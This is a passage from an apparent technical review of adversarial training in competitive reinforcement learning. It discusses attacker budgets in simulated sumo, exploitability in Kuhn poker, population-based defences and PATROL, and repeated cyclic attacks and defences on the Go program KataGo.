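Two timescales also made training steadier. The victim's score settled quickly, whereas with a single rate it kept swinging up and down. The score plot shows only one seed, because averaging several runs could hide the swings. That is a sensible way to illustrate the swings, but one seed doesn't show how often they happen.

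The victim's gradient was also much smaller with two timescales, but this is poor evidence of robustness. In matching pennies, the size of the victim's gradient is |y|, which depends only on the attacker's policy. Making the victim's steps a hundred times smaller hardly changes the average size of this gradient, although the victim becomes much less exploitable. A gradient can also be small because the victim is stuck at a local optimum, or because the attacker has stopped finding useful attacks.

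The next table gives the attacker's scores against victims trained for different budgets:

| Victim | Attack budget 0.3 | Attack budget 0.7 | Attack budget 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.59 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Trained at budget 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Trained at budget 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Trained at budget 1.0 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Under full control, a copy of the victim would score 0.50 against it on average, so 0.50 is parity. If an attacker scores s, its wins minus its losses, as a share of all bouts, equal 2s − 1. This difference is a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. The bound is 0.80 for the undefended victim and 0 for the victim trained at budget 1.0.

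An even score is a weaker result for the victim when the attacker has a smaller budget, because the victim controls all of its own actions while the attacker controls only some of the opponent's. A good victim should then hold the attacker's score below 0.50. For example, the victim trained at budget 0.3 scores evenly against an attacker with a budget of 0.7, but the victim trained at 0.7 holds an attacker with that budget to 0.43.

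### What the wrong budget costs

In each column of the table, the victim trained at the matching budget gives up the lowest score. Training against too weak an attacker raises the score given up by more than training against too strong an attacker. Under full control, the victim trained at 0.3 gives up 0.71, 0.21 more than the victim trained at 1.0. At an attack budget of 0.3, the victim trained at 1.0 gives up only 0.06 more than the one trained at 0.3.

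Matching pennies shows why. Suppose the victim wins when the coins match, and the original opponent always shows heads. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 can make the opponent show tails at most 30% of the time, so the victim's best policy is always heads. At 0.7 or 1.0, the attacker can make tails the more common choice, and the victim's safest policy is an even mix. These two policies give the following attacker scores:

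| Victim's policy | Attack budget 0.3 | Attack budget 0.7 | Attack budget 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | 0.30 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Even mix | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The victim that prepared for a weak attacker relies on the original opponent's habit, so it loses every round once the attacker has full control. The even mix earns somewhat less against a weak attacker but never does worse than break even. The sumo victims show the same pattern, with smaller differences.

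Part of the improvement at budget 0.3 may also come from practice against the original policy, which still chooses 70% of the opponent's actions. A victim could lower the attacker's score just by learning to beat that policy. To separate the two effects, researchers could train another victim against the original policy alone and attack that victim in the same way.

If the attacker's budget is unknown, training at 1.0 looks like the best choice based on the table. The table gives no margins of error, so the smallest differences, of 0.02 or 0.03, could be chance. *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025) supports the general pattern in a different setting, where the disturbances affect a robot's own actions. Policies learned fastest when the disturbances in training matched those in the test. One version of the method steadily raised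 the probability of a disturbance during training, which is similar to increasing the attack budget.

### How far to trust a score of 0.50

A score of 0.50 under full control means that 20 million steps of training produced an attacker no better than a copy of the victim. This gives a lower bound of zero on the victim's exploitability, which is compatible with any true level. The same procedure scored 0.90 against the undefended victim, so the attack can work, but it may suit some victims better than others.

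In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) found strong evidence of this problem in a related setting. Their attackers make small changes to what a simulated robot observes, instead of playing against it. They ran one attack method with 432 different settings against six defended policies. The strongest 5% of settings against one policy overlapped little with the strongest 5% against another. A tester who reuses a few settings can therefore conclude that a policy is robust when the attack was badly tuned. Earlier studies typically used 30 to 200 attackers per policy, while Andam and colleagues used 2,328.

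The type of attack matters too. One of their policies, for a two-legged walking robot, was trained against one type of learned attacker. It earned an average reward of 5,781 without an attack, 3,737 against the strongest attacker of that type, and 1,624 against an attacker of another type. Results varied widely, so the exact figures are uncertain, but testing only the familiar type of attack would have made the policy look much safer.

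Liu and colleagues used only PPO attackers and, unless they state otherwise, report averages over five seeds, so the strongest attacker could have scored more than the average. The policy networks were small, with 64 hidden units, and a larger network might learn attacks that these couldn't represent. No exact best response is available in RoboSumo to check how much the attackers missed.

Draws could also hide a weakness. With RoboSumo's standard rewards, an attacker that minimises the victim's reward gains three quarters as much from a draw as from a win, but the score counts a draw as half a win. If Liu and colleagues kept these rewards, an attacker might settle for safe draws and a score of 0.50, even if riskier tactics would score more. Reporting wins, draws and losses separately would show whether this happened.

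Each attacker got a reasonable amount of training, with two thirds as many steps as its victim, compared with less than 3% in Gleave and colleagues' sumo experiments. But the victims trained for only 30 million steps, while those in the earlier experiments had trained for at least 680 million, and 30 million may be too few for self-play or fictitious play to reach their best results. Liu and colleagues also don't list an entropy bonus among their PPO settings, and one can make a large difference to self-play in games with hidden information. Two timescales therefore worked better than these baselines over a short run, but longer or better-tuned self-play might close the gap.

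### Attackers that are too weak or too strong

Adversarial training works only if the attacker keeps exposing weaknesses. *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a "weak adversary dilemma", in which an attacker trained only to lower the victim's reward may stop improving, and the victim then overfits to its weak attacks. Zhang and colleagues therefore also reward the attacker directly for destabilizing the robot or making it fall. The game is then no longer zero-sum, so the convergence theorem for two learning rates doesn't apply.

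They trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motorised joints. The attacker could disturb the robot's sensor readings, actions and motors. In the sumo experiment the attacker acts at random times, but here it chose when to attack and was penalised for each step on which it did. It learned to leave the robot alone on flat ground and attack as the robot approached stairs.

In simulation, a policy trained with random disturbances succeeded 94.4% of the time under such disturbances but never under the learned attack. The adversarially trained policy succeeded 97.4% of the time under random disturbances and 95.7% under learned attack. The 95.7% figure is strong evidence of robustness only if the attacker had trained against the finished policy, which Zhang and colleagues don't specify.

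They also tested both policies on a real robot, with 20 attempts on each type of terrain:

| Terrain | Trained with random disturbances | Trained with an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 55% | 90% |
| Stairs | 45% | 85% |
| Gravel | 70% | 90% |
| Sand | 70% | 90% |
| Grass | 80% | 95% |

Overall, successes rose from 64 to 90 out of 100 attempts. This is good evidence that adversarial training can help outside simulation. The result doesn't measure exploitability, because stairs and gravel don't adapt to the robot's weaknesses.

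When the penalty for attacking was too high, attacks became rare and the policy learned less from them. When the attacker disturbed every step, the policy became overcautious, and if the disturbances were strong, it performed worse in calm conditions than the policy trained with random disturbances. The sumo results show less sign of such a drop in performance. Attackers with a budget of 0.3 scored 0.44 against the victim trained at budget 1.0. Those attackers could have copied the original opponent, so the opponent on its own presumably scores no more than about 0.44 against this victim.

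Attackers can also be too strong for the victim to learn much. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, where an attacker disturbed simulated robots that had to run, stand or balance. The attacker kept forcing the running robot into states it could hardly recover from, so the robot got little practice at running well. Weakening the attacker whenever the robot was already unstable raised the rewards, and strengthening it at those moments made training worse.

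They then froze each trained policy and trained a new attacker against it. With their full method, which also steadies the estimates of each action's value, the running robot earned an average of 300 under attack, compared with 258 for a standard form of adversarial training. The spread across five seeds was about 50 for each method, so the advantage is uncertain. Even so, the result suggests a drawback to simply giving the attacker a higher learning rate. The higher rate helps the attacker keep up with the victim, but early in training it could also leave the victim with only defeats to learn from.

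### Recent contests between robots

In *HARL-A*, Peterson, Allred and colleagues (2025) simulated sumo contests involving four-legged robots and wheeled rovers, with more realistic physics than earlier experiments. They trained the robots for 10 billion steps, over 300 times as many as Liu and colleagues used. The rovers learned to go for the other robots' legs, and the four-legged robots learned to drag rovers out of the ring. Training both teams at the same time also produced useful policies, although the researchers consider this less stable in theory than training them in turn.

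That result doesn't contradict the case for two timescales, because its measure of success was the win rate against a fixed early policy. Robots trained against that policy alone also improved by this measure. A robot with a rising win rate has learned to beat the old policy, but it might still lose easily to a newly trained attacker.

The same caution applies to humanoid boxing. In *X-Box*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) report a 97.6% win rate against the best earlier method, and their physical robots boxed without falling. In *RoboStriker*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained boxers with a form of neural fictitious self-play and ran them on real robots. Their argument that the resulting policies are close to an equilibrium depends on each update coming close to a best response, which is the hardest condition to meet or check in a game this large.

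*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring exploitability. In its game, two four-legged robots race to reach each other's end of a small field, and a robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first use adversarial training to build a safety filter, a program that corrects actions likely to lead to one of these failures. The robots then learn tactics by playing current and past opponents with the filter on.

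They estimated exploitability as the wins minus losses of the strongest opponent from a pool of policies trained with nine methods. The result was 0.11 for their method and between 0.54 and 0.75 for the other eight. Adding the filter to other policies after training changed their win rates by at most 7.4 percentage points, so training with the filter seems to matter. Against a human, the real robot succeeded in seven of ten attempts as attacker and seven of ten as defender.

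The high estimates for the other methods prove that those policies are exploitable. The 0.11 estimate is much weaker evidence that a policy is hard to exploit, because no opponent in the pool had trained specifically to beat the finished policy. Bui and colleagues attacked a humanoid sumo wrestler that easily beat an ordinary opponent but lost most of its bouts to a specially trained attacker.

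## Whether hardened policies withstand new attackers

A policy trained against an attacker usually learns to beat it, but often loses to a newly trained one. Researchers have seen this in games between simulated robots and, on a much larger scale, in Go. Hardening can still be worthwhile because it often increases the compute needed to find a new attack.

### Beating one attacker can make a policy worse

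In Kuhn poker, the king-only policy loses 1/3 of a chip per hand to an opponent who bets after every check and folds to every bet. Suppose player 1 retrains until it has a best response to that opponent. It now bets with a jack or queen, because the opponent always folds to a bet. With a king, it checks and then calls, because the opponent always bets after a check. Player 1 now wins 4/3 of a chip per hand.

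But a new opponent can exploit the fact that player 1 never bets the king. This opponent calls every bet with the queen or king, folds the jack to a bet, and never bets after a check. Player 1 loses half a chip per hand against it, so retraining has raised player 1's exploitability from 5/18 to 8/18. Replaying only the old attacker would have missed this increase, so testers have to train a new attacker against the finished policy.

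Not every study tests a hardened policy against attackers trained to exploit it. Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, point out that *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-Player Competitive Games* tested its retrained victims only with attackers trained against the original victim.

### Fine-tuning against one attacker

In the game You Shall Not Pass, Gleave and colleagues continued training the runner that had lost to an attacker, a blocker that lay on the ground. One copy of the runner trained only against this attacker. Another trained against either the attacker or an ordinary blocker, chosen at random before each game. In both cases the attacker's win rate fell from about 87% to about 10%.

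The first runner lost its ability to play against an ordinary blocker. The second did better, but the ordinary blocker still won 57% of games against it, up from 48% against the original runner. The researchers suggest that the original runner relied on cues that help in normal games but are easy for an attacker to manipulate.

They then trained a new attacker against each of the two runners. These attackers won at least as often as the first attacker had against the original runner, so hardening did not lower the measured exploitability. The new attackers also beat the original runner, so it must already have had the second weakness.

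The new attackers also lay on the ground, but they won by tripping the runner, whereas the first attacker had made it fall without touching it. Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign that retraining had removed one type of weakness, and they proposed training against a growing pool of attackers. They retrained one runner only once, so their experiment can't show whether further rounds would have worked.

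### Training against a population

Czempin and Gleave tested a simple version of that proposal. Their method trains one policy against n opponents, which differ only in their random starting parameters. It alternates between training the opponents against the policy and training the policy against all the opponents. Each opponent trains for as many steps as the policy, so the method takes n + 1 times as many steps as training the policy alone.

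The first test used Laser Tag, a game in which two players move around a grid and score by hitting each other with a beam of light. The policies trained for 25 million steps, and new attackers then trained against them for up to 50 million. Attackers took fewer than 15 million steps on average to get ahead of a self-play policy, and almost twice as many to get ahead of one that had trained with 80 opponents. Training with 20, 40 or 60 opponents also tended to slow attackers down, but the benefit of adding opponents shrank as their number grew.

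Training with 80 opponents takes about 2 billion steps (81 × 25 million), but it added fewer than 15 million steps to the average attack. Attackers that kept training still beat the hardened policies on average.

The average attacker's results against the self-play policies got worse from about step 20 million, which made these policies look safer by the end of the 50 million steps. But a real attacker could keep the best version from its training run, so this is a poor reason to prefer self-play. The self-play policies also varied widely, and some were hard to attack even though they had no special defence.

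The second game, Simple Push, has two landmarks, one of which is the target. The defender knows which, while the aggressor has to infer it from the defender's movements. Attacks on self-play policies failed in the ordinary game but succeeded once Czempin and Gleave let the players send each other one of 50 meaningless signals, which an optimal policy would ignore.

Training against two opponents was enough to protect the aggressor here, and using 4, 8 or 16 gave no clear further benefit. Attackers had to train for at least as many steps as the victim before they outperformed the opponents it had trained against, and after twice as many steps they were only slightly ahead. Czempin and Gleave suggest that the required population may depend on how many broad strategies a game allows rather than how many states it has. If so, a small population could be enough to defend a policy in a large game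 with few sensible strategies, but results from two small games aren't enough to confirm this.

They also argue that the extra computation is often tolerable. A policy's owner may be able to limit how many games an attacker can play against it, and many attackers have little computing power. The owner can also put spare computing power to use by training against a population once self-play has stopped improving the policy.

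### Aiming directly for an equilibrium

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *PATROL*, reject repeated retraining because it can cycle forever, as it does in matching pennies. They ran it for ten rounds in each of four games, and it did not settle in any of them. Their method keeps K policies for each player. In every round, they use PPO to train each policy against the strongest of the K opposing policies. After the last round, the method returns the strongest policy for each player.

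The aim is to shrink a gap between two results. For a pair of policies π₁ and π₂, this gap is

V(u₁, π₂) − V(π₁, u₂),

where u₁ is the population's strongest opponent for π₂, and u₂ is its strongest opponent for π₁. If these opponents were true best responses, the gap would equal NashConv.

Guo and colleagues prove that the policies approach an equilibrium, but the proof assumes a population large enough to contain those best responses. Their main experiments use only two policies per player. A small population can have no gap and still be exploitable. For example, if every policy in rock-paper-scissors plays rock, the gap is zero but each policy has an exploitability of 1. The proof also requires a smooth value function and suitable learning rates, and they say it doesn't cover games with alternating moves, such as Go and poker.

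The practical results are more encouraging. In seven toy games with known equilibria, PATROL found the equilibrium every time, while self-play and fictitious play often failed to converge. Tests in six larger games, including humanoid sumo and StarCraft II, used new attackers trained with either ordinary PPO or a method that rewards the attacker for changing the victim's actions. These attackers won less often against PATROL's policies than against self-play policies, although there was little difference in Sumo Ants. Training PATROL in You Shall Not Pass took 41.5 hours, compared with 24 for self-play, but this is still much less than training a population of 80 would take.

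The new attackers won less often on average than the policy's own training partner did. By the check that Holeček and Lisý use, this means the attacks fell short of a best response, although Guo and colleagues see it as confirmation of their guarantee. The results show that PATROL's policies are harder to attack with a given method and budget, but don't measure how exploitable they are.

Two later papers test similar defences outside two-player zero-sum games. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested PATROL and other defences in games with more than two parties, and reports that robustness collapsed against retrained attackers when the density of attackers also changed. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), adversarially trained policies scored well against new attackers in games where both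 players can gain. Neither result tests PATROL's guarantee, which applies only to two-player zero-sum games.

### Repeated attacks on KataGo

Go provides a much larger test. KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, learns by self-play and searches before each move. The amount of search is measured in visits, and KataGo plays better than any human at 64 visits or more, by the estimate of Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

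Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first trained an attacker against a 2022 version of KataGo that didn't search. The attacker won 99.9% of games by tricking KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. Its training took 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing when passing could still affect the result. The same attacker lost all 1,000 games against this version.

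A new attacker won all 1,048 games against the same protected program, and 95.7% of games when the program searched with 4,096 visits. In this cyclic attack, the attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attack also won 72% of games against the unprotected program at 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move. The attacker is a weak player in general and loses to human amateurs.

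In December 2022, KataGo's developer set 0.08% of its self-play games to start from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of its 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the hardened networks. It won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits and 17.5% at 100,000, still by capturing rings.

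Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions. Against the network from December 2023, one new attacker won 91% of games at 512 visits with an unrelated trick. It got KataGo to give away two stones in a position where the rule against repeating positions then stopped KataGo from recapturing. A second attacker used a ring and won 65% at 4,096 visits. The developer added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training, and by May 2024 both had almost stopped working. A third attacker then beat the May 2024 network with a larger ring:

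| Version of KataGo | Old attacker's wins | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, with the passing rule | 0%, no search | 95.7% at 4,096 visits |
| May 2023 | 0% at 32 visits | 47% at 4,096 visits |
| May 2024 | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits |

The May 2024 row gives the cleanest comparison because both attackers faced the same amount of search. If games are scored as in sumo, a 75% win rate implies an average exploitability of at least 0.5, provided the attacker played both colours equally often. The 47% win rate does not prove exploitability in this way, but it is good evidence of a specific weakness, since the attacker's method would fail against an amateur.

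More training on such positions didn't make KataGo steadily harder to beat. Ring attacks won 47%, 65% and 75% of games at 4,096 visits against three successive versions. The third attacker needed 293 GPU-days of additional training (days of work by one V100 graphics processor), compared with 1,155 for the May 2023 attacker. The comparison isn't quite fair because the third attacker started from the May 2023 one, but a real attacker could do the same.

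### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developer wanted to preserve its strength in normal games, so attacks made up only a tiny part of its training. Tseng and colleagues started from the 2022 network and trained it on a larger share of attacks. In each of nine rounds, the victim played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself until its win rate levelled off. The attacker then trained further against the new victim.

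At 256 visits, each victim soon beat its latest attacker in over 95% of games. But the ninth attacker, which no victim had trained against, won 59% of its games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536.

Two other attackers, trained without access to the earlier victims, won 81% and 91% of their games against the final victim at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096. By comparison, the original cyclic attacker had won 97% of its games against the 2022 network at 4,096 visits. The defence therefore made it much harder to train a successful attacker from an early starting point, at least against a victim that searches deeply.

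It also had a cost in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the 2022 network beat the final victim in 66% of games.

Both sides improved, but the attackers kept finding variations of the ring that the victims had not learned to handle. Later victims generally beat all the earlier attackers at 16 visits or more, and later attackers beat earlier victims. Each victim's training data also still included games from all the earlier rounds, so cycling doesn't explain why the defence failed. A human who understood one variation could almost certainly defend against them all by capturing the group inside the ring in time.

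The attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly, but the ninth attacker beat the victims from those rounds too, which suggests that the earlier attackers had got stuck. A tester who had stopped at one of those rounds might have wrongly concluded that the victim was robust. The convergence theorem for adversarial training assumes that the attacker stays close to a best response. Giving the attackers 18 times as much computation as the victims (5,114 GPU-days against 282) was not enough to ensure this.

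### Changing the network

KataGo's developer had suggested that the type of network might cause this weakness. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and may therefore be poor at recognising a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits, but a new attacker still won 78% of games against it at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings.

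Training this attacker, including the training behind its starting point, took over four times as much computation as training the transformer. However, the original cyclic attacker, which had never trained against a transformer, already won 2.5% of games against this one at 512 visits, so the two types of network probably share the weakness.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) combined both types in one network. On positions from 24 recorded games by the cyclic attacker, this lowered the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. The comparison suggests that the mixed network handles rings better, but it uses a known attacker's games, so it doesn't show what a new attacker could do.

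Self-play is a more likely common cause. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, KataGo's developer, lightvector, recalled finding the same weakness in about 2020 or 2021 in other Go programs that also learned by self-play. A program that only plays copies of itself may never face an opponent that builds such a ring on purpose, so its training does little to teach it how to judge one.

### Too few attackers, or too large a game

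One explanation for these failures is that the attackers in training were too few or too weak. Another is that robustness against the worst opponent is not practically achievable in large games. Zero exploitability is certainly not achievable in Go, because nobody can compute perfect play. The practical question is whether training can make successful attacks too hard to find.

Defending against a known attack takes relatively little compute, which supports the first explanation. Most defence rounds in Go took fewer than 40 GPU-days, while the attacks took between 238 and 1,195. Tseng and colleagues therefore think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might make a Go program fully robust, and that the main obstacle is how long attacks take to find. The attacks in their nine rounds also varied little, since every attacker used some form of ring. Wang and colleagues likewise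 consider it plausible that with much more adversarial training, exploiting KataGo would take an impractical amount of compute.

The poor generalisation of the defences supports the second explanation. If a network must train on almost every variation of an attack before it can resist them all, the number of attackers needed could grow too fast for any realistic budget. KataGo trained on ring positions for over a year, and a new ring still beat it. The diminishing returns in Laser Tag also support this explanation. In addition, the successful attackers of the hardened Go networks used only 5% to 26% as much computation as those networks, even counting the training they had inherited.

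Human amateurs can resist the ring attacks without perfect play or long experience of them, so a Go program shouldn't need either. But human players might have weaknesses of their own, and nobody has looked for them by training an attacker over millions of games against one fixed player.

The failures in Go also involve only particular training methods. Tseng and colleagues list PSRO and the regularised method behind DeepNash as untested alternatives that might find and remove such weaknesses during ordinary training. They also suggest letting the victim keep learning while it is under attack. An attacker would have to beat a changing opponent, so the exploitability of any one fixed policy would no longer measure the risk.
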